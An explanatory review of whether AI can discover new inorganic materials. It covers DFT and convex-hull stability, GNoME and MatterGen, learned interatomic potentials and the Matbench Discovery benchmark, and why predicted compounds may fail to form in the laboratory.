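# Whether AI can discover new materials, and what laboratory experiment adds

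## What counts as discovering a material?

Materials discovery is the search for new, useful solids for batteries, magnets, solar cells, pigments and many other products. Most recent work using artificial intelligence (AI) for this search deals with inorganic crystals, which are oxides, salts, alloys and similar compounds whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. The standard catalogue of known inorganic crystals, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), has about 200,000 entries, according to Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*.

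Far more possible materials remain unexplored. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) estimates that chemists can choose four elements from the 80 or so useful ones in about 1.6 million ways. Each combination can also vary in its proportions and in how its atoms are arranged. No laboratory can test all of these possibilities, so researchers now often calculate first and experiment afterwards. In November 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of nearly 385,000 crystals that its researchers had predicted to be stable, using neural networks and quantum-mechanical calculations. How many of these crystals count as discoveries depends on the definition of discovery.

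### Four achievements with one name

People use "discovered" for at least four things. A researcher can predict that certain elements, in certain proportions, will form a stable crystal. A chemist can make the crystal and show that the sample contains it. A physicist or engineer can measure a useful property, such as high conductivity or strong magnetism. A manufacturer can produce the material by the kilogram or tonne at a price buyers will pay.

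A compound can meet some of these criteria but not others. Three large public databases of calculated crystals all list ZrPt₅Si, a compound of zirconium, platinum and silicon, as stable. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, melted the three elements together, held the product at 1000 °C for a week, and found that 97% of it by weight was ZrPt₅Si in the predicted structure. Their experiment tested whether the compound exists and has that structure, not whether it is useful. Five of every seven atoms in it are platinum, so it would be expensive to manufacture.

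Some predicted compounds cannot be produced on a large scale, even if the calculations are sound. DeepMind's list includes about 6,750 compounds of actinium, a radioactive metal so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), which gives that count, proposes that an important prediction should be credible (a laboratory could make the compound), novel (more than a trivial extension of a known one) and useful. It adds that materials chemists customarily call a compound a "material" only once it shows some utility. Many papers in this debate do not follow that custom, and "new materials" in a headline often means new compounds or new database entries.

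The steps also need not follow closely on one another. In an earlier study of major breakthroughs, including high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, Cheetham and Seshadri concluded that most came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. If they are right, a longer list of compounds is valuable mainly as a place to search, and the searching is a large part of the work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers state whether they are reporting a design, an executed material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

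### Composition, structure and phase

Composition and crystal structure together define an inorganic crystal, as Bartel explains in *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids*. Composition is the set of elements in the crystal and their proportions, and crystal structure is the repeating pattern of its atoms. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon but have very different structures. Chemists call such alternatives polymorphs.

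A phase is a part of a sample that has the same structure and composition throughout. A powder heated in a furnace often contains several phases, such as the intended compound, an unwanted by-product, and unreacted starting powder.

### What the calculation gives

To judge whether a proposed crystal is stable, researchers need its energy, which they usually calculate with density functional theory (DFT). The electrons in a solid obey the Schrödinger equation, but solving it exactly for many interacting electrons takes too much computation to be practical. DFT replaces the real electrons with fictitious ones that move independently of each other and have the same total density at every point. One term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, accounts for everything this substitution leaves out. Theorists have proved that an exact functional exists, but nobody knows what it is. *Semi-Local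 Exchange-Correlation Approximations in Density Functional Theory* (2026) reports more than 600 approximations to it, and the usefulness of a DFT result depends largely on the quality of the approximation. The big materials databases rely mainly on one family, the generalized gradient approximation, which estimates the term at each point from the electron density there and how steeply it is changing.

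The researcher supplies a trial arrangement of atoms in a unit cell, a small box that repeats in all directions. The program computes the total energy and the force on each atom, shifts the atoms slightly, and repeats until the forces are close to zero. The result is the energy of a perfect crystal at absolute zero. This energy doesn't include the effects of heat, which can make a different compound the most stable at furnace temperatures. The calculation also leaves out how atoms would move from the starting powders into the new crystal.

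A total energy means little by itself. Researchers therefore subtract the energies of the pure elements to get the formation energy. For barium titanate, the worked example in the Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* documentation (the Materials Project is one of the big open databases), the sum is

ΔE_f = E(BaTiO₃) − μ(Ba) − μ(Ti) − 3μ(O),

where each μ is the energy per atom of the pure element. Dividing by the five atoms in the formula gives a value per atom, in electronvolts (eV). A negative value means that the compound has less energy than its separate elements and will not fall apart into them.

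A compound with a negative formation energy may still decompose into other substances. Of 85,014 compounds from the Materials Project, Bartel counts 46,582, about 55%, that have a negative formation energy but are unstable because some mixture of other compounds has lower energy. Researchers use the convex hull to find that mixture.

### The convex hull, with numbers

For two elements, A and B, a diagram can plot formation energy per atom against the fraction of B atoms, which runs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Pure A and pure B have zero formation energy by definition. If the only known compound is AB, with a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom, its point lies in the middle of the diagram, below the other two. The convex hull is the line a string would follow if pulled taut underneath all three points, from A down to AB and up to B.

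A computer search proposes A₃B, in which a quarter of the atoms are B. The four atoms of A₃B could rearrange themselves into two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB:

A₃B → 2A + AB

Two of the atoms would then have an energy of 0 and two an energy of −0.50, an average of −0.25. The string passes through this value at the A₃B position, so any A₃B crystal must have an average energy below it to be stable.

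If DFT gives the candidate A₃B an energy of −0.20 eV per atom, it lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. It would release that much energy by separating into A and AB, so DFT predicts that it decomposes. This distance is called the energy above the hull, and it is the number most often reported in the field. If DFT instead gives −0.28 eV per atom, A₃B lies 0.03 eV per atom below the existing hull, which has to be redrawn to pass through it. Its energy above the hull is then zero, and DFT predicts that it is stable, with a safety margin of 0.03 eV per atom.

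Those margins are thin, and the table shows what it takes to lose one.

| Case (energies in eV per atom) | A₃B | Best mixture of other phases | Prediction for A₃B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 above the hull, decomposes |
| Second candidate | −0.28 | −0.25 | on the hull, stable |
| Second candidate, energy really 0.04 higher | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 above, decomposes |
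| Second candidate, AB really at −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.29 | 0.01 above, decomposes |
| Second candidate, and someone finds A₂B at −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.30 | 0.02 above, decomposes |

An error of a few hundredths of an eV in the energy of the candidate or its competitor reverses the prediction. Errors can also make a stable material look unstable. If the first candidate's true energy were 0.06 eV lower than calculated, it would be stable. In the last row of the table, the energies are all correct, but the hull was missing a compound. Each new compound can only lower the hull, so a prediction of stability always means that the material is stable against the compounds listed so far.

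Real compounds fall in the same narrow range. In the Materials Project set, Bartel and colleagues found that formation energies averaged −1.42 eV per atom, while the energies that decide stability averaged 0.06, with a typical spread of 0.12. When a compound competes with a mix of other compounds, which is the most common case, DFT differs from the measured value by about 0.03 on average. Databases also sometimes disagree about whether a compound is stable. Of 31 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make and that appear in more than one database, 14 are below the hull in one and above it in another.

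With three elements, the horizontal axis becomes a triangle and the string becomes a surface. With four or more, the diagram has too many dimensions to draw, but the calculation is the same.

A compound above the hull can still exist. Diamond has slightly more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it persists because it changes to graphite immeasurably slowly. Chemists call such a compound metastable. About half of the experimentally reported compounds in the ICSD are on the calculated hull, and 90% of the rest are within 0.067 eV per atom of it, according to a survey cited in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026). Chemists also fail to make some compounds that are on the hull. Whether an available laboratory method can produce a compound, called its synthesizability, is therefore a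 separate question from its stability, though proximity to the hull is a reasonable first filter.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

If a chessboard has an iron atom on every black square and a cobalt atom on every white one, it represents an ordered compound, because each element has its own sites. If the same 64 atoms are instead placed at random, one to a square, the composition and the grid stay the same but the compound is disordered. A crystallographer then records every square as half iron and half cobalt, which is an average, since each square holds a single atom of one element or the other.

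Disorder of this kind is common. Potassium chloride and table salt (sodium chloride) can blend in any ratio into a crystal called a solid solution, in which sodium and potassium share the same sites. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that about half of the ICSD's entries have some form of site disorder. The hulls in the big databases consist of ordered crystals, because a DFT calculation needs a definite atom at each position in its small box, and at absolute zero randomness does not lower a crystal's free energy. At furnace temperatures it does. For an equal mixture of two elements, the formula in Bartel's review gives a reduction of at most about 0.06 eV per atom at 1000 kelvin, which is more than either margin in the A₃B example.

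Cheetham and Seshadri discuss TbSmSeO₂, a compound on the DeepMind list in which terbium and samarium occupy separate sites. They argue that the two ions would almost certainly mix in a real crystal, because they have the same charge and similar radii of 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Whether making the mixed version counts as making the predicted compound is disputed.

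### Making a solid

The usual way to make an inorganic compound, called solid-state synthesis, has changed little in outline for a long time. Chemists weigh out starting powders, or precursors, so that the elements are in the right proportions. They mix and grind the powders, heat the mixture, grind and heat it again, and measure what they have made. For one preparation in *Assessing Thermodynamic Selectivity of Solid-State Reactions* (2023), the chemists ground the powders with a mortar and pestle, heated them at 900 °C for 5 hours, reground them, and heated them for another 24 hours at about 1220 °C. For another, they pressed the powder into a pellet with two tons of force and heated it for only 7 to 10 minutes at 1100 °C.

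Solid-state synthesis uses heat because atoms move very slowly through solids. It uses grinding because grains react only where they touch, and a layer of product soon separates the remaining reactants. Reactions can also occur while the mixture is heating up. *Observing and modeling the sequential pairwise reactions that drive solid-state ceramic synthesis* (2020) used X-rays to track the crystals in a mixture of yttrium, barium and copper compounds as it was heated to 940 °C. The compounds had been milled for three hours in the 1:2:3 metal ratio of a well-known high-temperature superconductor.

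A material's recipe is the full set of precursors, temperatures, times and gases used to make it, and it matters a great deal to the result. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) tried to make eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions, with the starting powders fixed for each oxide. Milling also varied but made little difference. For one oxide, the share of the wanted compound in the product ranged from zero to 100%. Seven of the 240 attempts gave no measurement because the sample had fused to its crucible, evaporated or gone missing.

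Di Gianluca and colleagues used another synthesis method, arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the pure elements together in seconds. It is cheap, and it suits metals better than compounds containing elements that are normally gases, such as oxygen.

### Finding out what is in the sample

The measurement that follows is nearly always powder X-ray diffraction (XRD). An instrument directs X-rays of one wavelength λ at the powder and records the intensity scattered at each angle. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect strongly only at angles θ that satisfy λ = 2d sin θ, where the reflected waves reinforce each other. This produces a pattern of sharp peaks. Their positions depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

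Identification starts with matching a sample's diffraction pattern to a reference. In 1938 the chemist J. D. Hanawalt introduced a scheme that indexed known substances by the strongest peaks in their patterns, and software still uses a refined version of it to search databases of reference patterns, as Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) recount in *Dara*. For a compound nobody has made before, the reference is a pattern calculated from the predicted structure.

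The second step is Rietveld refinement. The analyst proposes a model, say 90% of the target compound and 10% of a leftover oxide, and computes the whole pattern it would produce. A program then adjusts the cell sizes, the proportions of the phases, the peak shapes and sometimes the occupancy of individual sites to minimize the squared difference from the measured pattern. A good refinement gives the weight fraction of each phase and the dimensions of its unit cell. Purity percentages in this field, including the ones quoted above, usually come from this procedure.

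Refinement can often tell order from disorder. An ordered structure repeats over a longer distance than a disordered one, which produces extra, usually weak, peaks called superlattice lines. The predicted structure of Hf₂MoIr, a hafnium compound in which molybdenum and iridium have separate sites, should give such a line at 23.6° in the instrument Di Gianluca and colleagues used. They saw none and concluded that the two metals had mixed. The test fails for iron and cobalt because they differ by only one electron. In the aluminium compounds the group made, the extra lines would reach at most 0.04% of the height of the strongest peak, and ordered and disordered models fitted the data equally well. Van Tilborg's group had the same problem with one of its eight oxides, which has a well-known disordered form and an ordered form that nobody has reported. The chemists could not reliably tell which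 they had.

A good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Diffraction shows structure but very little directly about composition, so several different mixtures can fit the same pattern. For example, a single new solid solution can look much like a mixture of the two known compounds at either end of its composition range. Fei and colleagues' program searches combinations of up to five known phases and returns every one that fits, leaving the choice to a chemist or another instrument. The usual numerical score for a refinement is little help with that choice. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) reports that the score errs in both directions and that expert crystallographers therefore judge the plotted pattern by eye.

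Leeman and colleagues ask for more than a good fit to the diffraction pattern before anyone claims a new compound. The chemist should first try to explain the pattern with known compounds, including the unreacted precursors. When two models fit about equally well, the chemist should prefer the simpler one, because a less symmetrical structure has more adjustable numbers and will fit better for that reason alone. The chemist should also measure the composition by an independent method, such as measuring the X-rays that each element emits under an electron beam. This measurement usually averages over a large part of the sample, so the result for a mixture may not match any compound in it. Separating a mixture of oxides is often impractical, so chemists normally want a nearly pure sample first.

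## How do AI systems propose new materials?

AI systems that propose new crystals learn from earlier density functional theory (DFT) calculations, and researchers then check the best proposals with DFT. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) estimates that experimenters have tested about 100,000 combinations of elements and simulations have covered about 10 million, but simple chemical rules allow more than 10 billion compounds of four elements. Some AI systems alter known crystals and rank the results, while others generate crystals from random noise. Both kinds now often use learned interatomic potentials, which are neural networks that approximate DFT in a small fraction of the computing time.

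### The databases

Three open databases supply most of the training data. The Materials Project had about 154,000 crystals when Riebesell and colleagues built their benchmark. It stores each crystal's starting structure, final structure and the calculation steps in between. The Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), from Northwestern University, had about a million compounds by 2022. Alexandria is even larger. Its creators used machine learning to choose which hypothetical compounds to calculate, and developers have trained potentials on about three million of its crystals.

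All three databases mix crystals that chemists have made with hypothetical ones, which researchers usually create by putting different elements into a known structure. Most of the energies come from PBE, a widely used version of the generalized gradient approximation.

### GNoME: altering known crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is the best-known search of this kind. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe a cycle in which they proposed candidates, ranked them with a neural network, checked the best with DFT, and retrained the network on the results.

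Most candidates came from swapping elements in known crystals. Older programs used known compounds to estimate how readily one ion replaces another, so they favoured swaps that chemists had already seen. Merchant and colleagues removed the penalty on rare swaps and also let a swap replace only some of an element's atoms. Replacing every B atom in A₂B₂O₆ gives another compound of the same type, but replacing half of them gives A₂BB′O₆, a double perovskite, which full swaps cannot produce. About 232,000 of the project's final stable structures trace back to a partial swap. The team generated more than a billion candidates this way.

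DFT could not check a billion crystals, so a graph neural network estimated their energies. The network treats each atom as a node and connects atoms less than 4 ångströms apart. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that identifies its element. In each round of "message passing", every atom combines its neighbours' numbers with its own, taking the distances into account. After about three rounds, an atom's numbers reflect its wider surroundings, and a final layer turns the numbers for the whole crystal into an energy estimate.

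A crystal with newly substituted elements still has its parent's atomic spacing, which may be wrong for those elements. The team therefore evaluated each candidate at 20 volumes, from 80% to 120% of the original, and kept the lowest energy. They also took the median prediction of ten networks. The filter let through candidates up to 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, because a stricter cutoff would have rejected more crystals that are stable according to DFT.

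DFT then relaxed the selected candidates, moving their atoms until the forces were close to zero, and calculated their energies. The new energies became training data, and the stable crystals became parents for the next round of swaps. The first network, trained on about 69,000 Materials Project crystals, had an average error of 0.021 eV per atom. After six rounds, the error was 0.011 eV per atom.

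A candidate counted as a hit if the network selected it and DFT calculations then showed it was stable compared with the Materials Project, with no laboratory work required. The hit rate rose from under 6% to over 80%. In a separate search, the network's only input was a chemical formula. For each promising formula, the team generated 100 random arrangements of the atoms and relaxed them with DFT. The hit rate in this search rose from under 3% to 33%, compared with about 1% in earlier work.

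### What GNoME's numbers count

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the materials in earlier databases. Many of these structures compete with one another, so when the team recalculated the hull with all of them included, only 381,000, about one in six, were on it. (The list DeepMind released is slightly longer.) The new structures also pushed at least 5,000 previously stable materials off the hull, and later discoveries could do the same to GNoME's structures.

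"Stable" therefore meant on the convex hull of all the crystals calculated so far, using PBE energies. Merchant and colleagues tested how much this depended on PBE by recalculating some of the crystals with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional that takes about five times as long. Of the two- and three-element crystals, 84% remained stable, compared with about 90% for the Materials Project. The researchers listed heat vibrations, disorder and synthesizability as open problems.

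GNoME's crystals include 736 that match structures chemists had made independently, and 184 of those date from after the project began. The matches cannot be used to calculate a laboratory success rate, because chemists had not tried to make most of the other crystals. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), led with the figure of 2.2 million crystals and described 380,000 of them as stable materials "that could power future technologies". Both figures count predicted crystals, and chemists dispute how many of them are new.

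### MatterGen: starting from noise

Altering known crystals mostly produces similar ones. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's MatterGen, which instead generates crystals from noise. MatterGen is a diffusion model, the same general kind of system that produces images from text. During training, a program corrupts known crystals in many small random steps, and a neural network learns to reverse the corruption.

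A crystal has three parts to corrupt, and each needs its own kind of noise:

- The atoms' positions shift at random until they are spread evenly through the unit cell. An atom that leaves one side of the cell re-enters on the other, because the cell repeats.
- The unit cell drifts towards a cube with the average density of the training crystals.
- The elements disappear one atom at a time, until every atom is a blank.

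To generate a crystal, MatterGen starts with blank atoms at random positions in a random box and reverses all three processes. It must reverse them together because the right distance between two atoms depends on which elements they are, and the right size of the box depends on both the elements and the distances. For the positions, the network estimates the "score", ∇ log p(x), the direction in which the arrangement x becomes more probable fastest. The network is designed so that rotating the crystal rotates the predicted direction with it, which means it doesn't have to learn this from examples.

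The training set had 607,683 crystals from the Materials Project and Alexandria, with at most 20 atoms in the unit cell. That makes a general generator. To steer it towards a property c, such as a certain hardness or a certain set of elements, Zeni and colleagues add small adjustable modules and train them on crystals whose property DFT has already calculated. At each step of generation, the program then computes the score with and without the target and exaggerates the difference:

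s = s(x) + γ [s(x | c) − s(x)]

With γ above 1, the crystal moves more strongly towards the target than the training data alone would suggest.

This works with few labelled examples. The team had only 5,000 crystals with a calculated bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, and just two of them exceeded 400 gigapascals (GPa). With a limit of 180 DFT property calculations, MatterGen found 106 new structures above 400 GPa, while screening existing candidates found 40. Some of the 106 may be versions of the same alloy in slightly different proportions.

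Steering can also target crystals that are not quite stable. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes using MatterGen to search for crystals of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen with a target energy about 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The useful ferroelectric form of hafnium oxide, which has a switchable electric polarization, is typically about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form, so a search restricted to the hull would miss it.

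### How many of MatterGen's crystals are stable and new?

Zeni and colleagues counted a crystal as stable if its energy after DFT relaxation was no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, a looser definition than GNoME's. Under it, the first A₃B candidate in the worked example above would count as stable even though it decomposes. The team relaxed 1,024 generated structures and compared them with two hulls.

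| Reference hull | Within 0.1 eV per atom | Below the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Materials Project | 78% | 13% |
| Materials Project, Alexandria and ICSD combined | 75% | 3% |

The share of crystals that pass differs greatly between the two thresholds. Calculating the hull from more known compounds also cut the share below it from 13% to 3%. These rates are not directly comparable with GNoME's 80%, which applies only to candidates that had already passed a filter.

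Sixty-one percent of the structures MatterGen generated matched nothing in the reference collection, which for this comparison also included 117,652 disordered crystals. All the structures were unique in a sample of 1,000, but only 52% were in a sample of 10 million. There is a separate dispute over how to decide whether a structure is new.

MatterGen's advantage over older methods depends on the problem. For systems of three or four elements, element swapping found crystals on the hull about as efficiently as MatterGen, or more efficiently. For five elements, MatterGen did better with 10,240 samples than swapping with about 70,000 or random search with 600,000. MatterGen also produces too many crystals with no symmetry beyond the repetition of the unit cell, especially large ones. In the one laboratory test the team reported, chemists made one of four selected compounds, in a disordered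 form.

Flow matching, an alternative to diffusion, trains a network to move atoms along a smooth path from noise to a finished crystal. *Open Materials Generation with Stochastic Interpolants* (2025) treats it as an open question which approach is better. Other researchers combine atomistic models with language-model agents, as in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026).

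### Learned interatomic potentials

Swapping and generators both usually produce too many candidates to check with DFT. Riebesell and colleagues report that DFT takes up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer. DFT simulations of moving atoms rarely go beyond a few hundred atoms and a few hundred picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

A learned interatomic potential takes the elements and positions of a set of atoms and predicts their energy and the force on each atom. It is trained on DFT calculations that were run to build materials databases. When DFT relaxes a crystal, it calculates the energy and forces at every step, and each step can serve as a training example. The most common training set, MPtrj, has 1.58 million of these steps, called snapshots, from 146,000 Materials Project crystals. A snapshot of a crystal with 30 atoms in its unit cell provides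 one energy but 90 force values, three for each atom, so forces are most of the information.

In most potentials, the network predicts only the energy, and the force on an atom is the downhill slope of that energy as the atom moves. Training adjusts the network to reduce a combined error. For the potential that Merchant and colleagues trained on GNoME's data, it was

L = λ_E · H(Ê/N − E/N) + λ_F · Σ H(−∂Ê/∂r − F)

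averaged over a batch of structures. Here E and F are the DFT energy and forces, Ê is the predicted energy, N is the number of atoms and r stands for the atoms' positions. The sum runs over every atom and direction. The function H squares small errors but lets large ones grow only in proportion, so that a few bad calculations do not dominate. The weights λ_E and λ_F set the balance between energies and forces, and in this case were 1 and 0.05. Many later potentials also learn stress, which describes how the energy changes as the cell stretches.

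Once trained, the potential can replace DFT in relaxing a candidate and calculating its final energy. The GNoME potential took about 14 milliseconds to calculate the forces in a system of 50 atoms. This speed makes new searches practical. The review *Low-Dimensional Materials* describes one such search, in which Bagheri and colleagues screened more than 150,000 crystals and found 9,139 whose atoms bond strongly only within sheets, chains or clusters.

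### The Matbench Discovery benchmark

Matbench Discovery is the standard comparison of these models. Its main task imitates a search for new crystals. A model sees each crystal before relaxation and predicts whether DFT would place it on or below the Materials Project hull. The test set began as 257,487 crystals made by swapping elements in Materials Project structures. Riebesell and colleagues removed duplicates and overlaps with the training data, leaving 215,488. DFT places about 33,000 of these, or 15%, on or below the hull.

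Precision is the share of crystals the model labels stable that really are stable according to DFT. Recall is the share of all the stable crystals that the model finds. The main score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark also reports how much better the model does than random picking. Random picking would be right 15% of the time, so the maximum possible improvement is about 6.5-fold.

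Average energy error alone is a poor guide to how well a model identifies stable crystals, because small energy differences near the hull decide whether a crystal is classified as stable. Some models with respectable average errors classified crystals badly. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* also explains that the hull always uses DFT energies, so when a model overestimates the energy of every compound containing a certain element, the errors for a crystal and its competing compounds don't cancel.

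The table shows selected entries from the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in late November 2026. The overall ranking uses a combined score, the CPS, which is 50% F1, 40% accuracy in predicting how well crystals conduct heat, and 10% accuracy in predicting the relaxed positions of the atoms.

| Model | Added | Training snapshots | F1 | Energy error (eV per atom) | Heat-conduction error (0 is best, 2 worst) | CPS |
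|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | September 2022 | 188,000 | 0.569 | 0.075 | 1.409 | 0.428 |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 1.58 million | 0.669 | 0.057 | 0.682 | 0.637 |
| eqV2 M | October 2024 | 102 million | 0.917 | 0.020 | 1.771 | 0.558 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 113 million | 0.925 | 0.018 | 0.170 | 0.888 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 113 million | 0.935 | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.913 |

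The last model in the table ranks first. About 93% of the crystals it labels stable are stable according to DFT, and it finds about 94% of the stable ones. Its average energy error is 0.017 eV per atom. That is smaller than the typical difference between DFT and experiment for the energies that decide stability, which Bartel and colleagues put at about 0.03 eV per atom.

Larger training sets account for much of the progress. The same eSEN design has an F1 score of 0.831 when trained only on MPtrj, and 0.925 with the set of 113 million snapshots. Small models are still useful. *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget*, by Koker, Kotak and Smidt, describes one that took 100 hours of graphics-processor time to train and scores 0.751.

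Since late 2024 the F1 scores of the best models have hardly changed, and most of the gains have been in predicting heat conduction. The top-ranked model changes often. According to NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* (2026), PET-OAM-XL, from the Swiss university EPFL, reached first place early in the year. By late November it was eighth.

### Where good scores have not carried over

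In the eqV2 M row, F1 is close to the best but the heat-conduction error is nearly as high as possible, so a model can sort crystals very well and still predict their atoms' motion poorly. eqV2 M predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy. Heat conduction depends on how the forces change when atoms move slightly, and models that do not derive forces from a single energy function often get this wrong.

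Simulations at realistic temperatures are a harder test. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) used DFT to simulate the moving atoms of 17 materials at 293 to 1500 kelvin, then ran 15 potentials under the same conditions. The newest generation of potentials had a median force error of 0.054 eV per ångström, against 0.166 for the oldest, and on average it also reproduced the distances between atoms better. But some errors in those distances were large. For the platinum–cobalt alloy Pt₃Co, the error was 21.5% with UMA-M-P1, one of the newest potentials, and 12.2% with the worst of the oldest. The typical error in pressure was no lower for the newest generation than for the oldest. Pressure errors make a simulated crystal swell or shrink when its cell is free to change size.

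The leaderboard now includes a score for such simulations and another for the energy of two identical atoms at different distances, but neither counts towards the CPS. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FACTO*, ranked 46 models by adding up their positions on all three scores. Prophet-OAME-MBD, second on the leaderboard's CPS, came 26th. The exact order deserves some caution, because Liu and colleagues' own potentials took the top four places and the simulation score partly rewards speed. Matbench Discovery's *Molecular Dynamics Metrics* also labels the simulation test preliminary. Still, the leading DPA model is weak on pairs of atoms, scoring 0.141 on that test, while many lower-ranked potentials score above 0.6.

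One likely cause is the training data, which consist mostly of crystals at or near their lowest energy. Atoms in a hot solid, at a surface or in the middle of a reaction are often in arrangements that are rare in those data. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of their PET-OAM model dropped dramatically on molecules and surfaces, which its training data lack. These models sometimes do well on unfamiliar materials, though. In *MOFSimBench* (2025), the best potentials outperformed a long-established hand-built force field on metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals of metal atoms linked by organic molecules.

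Few tests compare potentials with experimental measurements instead of DFT. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) does, using about 1,500 minerals. Two older potentials, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed on more than 85% of the simulations. The more recent UMA and MACE-OMAT ran stably, but their predicted densities were off by 5.3% and 6.9% on average, above the practical limit, which Mannan and colleagues put at 2–3%. Errors were typically two to three times larger for minerals with disordered sites than for minerals at ordinary conditions. The Orb potential completed every simulation, yet its errors in elastic stiffness were above 80%. Mannan and colleagues found no reliable early sign of which simulations would fail.

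### Errors inherited from DFT

A potential trained on DFT data also reproduces DFT's errors. A perfect F1 on Matbench Discovery would mean perfect agreement with PBE, including where PBE puts a compound on the wrong side of the hull. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) notes that functionals like PBE often give poor values for the energy barriers that atoms cross during a reaction, so a potential trained on them cannot learn the correct barriers. Gawkowski and colleagues trace the poor pressure predictions to the DFT stress values in the training sets.

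Adding more data of the same kind does not remove these errors, because the model learns to reproduce them. A test set calculated with the same functional cannot reveal them either, so Mannan and colleagues criticize the field's usual practice of training and testing on DFT as circular.

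## Why can a compound that looks stable on a computer fail to form?

A compound on the calculated convex hull can fail to form for thermodynamic or kinetic reasons. In a thermodynamic failure, something else is more stable under the conditions in the furnace, and the calculation missed this because its energies were wrong or left out an effect such as heat. Heating the sample for longer does not help. In a kinetic failure, the compound is the most stable outcome, but the atoms move too slowly to form it or settle into another solid first. A longer firing or different starting powders may then work.

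Small effects can cause a thermodynamic failure. Most of the compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make were less than 30 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below the hull in OQMD. The table gives the rough size of each effect.

| Cause | Typical size | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the DFT energy | 35–70 meV per atom | A better energy calculation |
| Competing compound missing from the hull | From nothing to over 100 meV per atom | Calculating the competitor |
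| Furnace heat | 50–200 meV per atom in formation energy at 900 kelvin | Free energies in place of energies |
| Disorder | Tens of meV per atom at 1000 °C | The ordering energy and the mixing entropy |
| Oxygen pressure | About 125 meV per oxygen atom for each tenfold change at 1000 °C | Free energies that include the gas |
| Slow reactions and stable intermediates | Delays of hours to weeks | Following the reaction as it happens |
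| Evaporation | Usually under 2% of the mass, sometimes over 10% | Weighing the sample |

### Errors in the DFT energy

DFT's errors are largest when it compares a compound with its pure elements. *The role of decomposition reactions in assessing first-principles predictions of solid stability* (Bartel, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) compared calculated formation energies with measured ones for 1,012 compounds. The average error was 196 meV per atom for PBE, the functional behind most database entries, and 88 meV per atom for SCAN, the functional from which r²SCAN descends. PBE makes compounds look less stable than they are, especially when one of the elements is a gas such as oxygen.

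Stability usually depends on how a compound's energy compares with the energies of other compounds, and much of the error in the calculated energies cancels in that comparison. An oxide and the oxides it might turn into hold their oxygen in similar ways, so PBE's errors for them are similar. For the 231 compounds that compete only with other compounds, PBE and SCAN each differed from experiment by about 35 meV per atom. For a wider set of 646, which included compounds that partly break down into elements, PBE differed by 70 meV per atom and SCAN by 59. Two published collections of measured values differ from each other by about 30 meV per atom, so experiments cannot test calculations much more finely than that.

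An average error of 35 meV is enough to produce wrong predictions about familiar compounds. In *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculated what should form when barium oxide reacts with titanium dioxide. PBE favoured Ba₂TiO₄, while r²SCAN and measured energies both favour barium titanate, BaTiO₃. In *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe NiCl₃, which is stable according to PBE but 109 meV per atom above the hull according to SCAN. The only nickel chloride that experimenters have found to be stable is NiCl₂.

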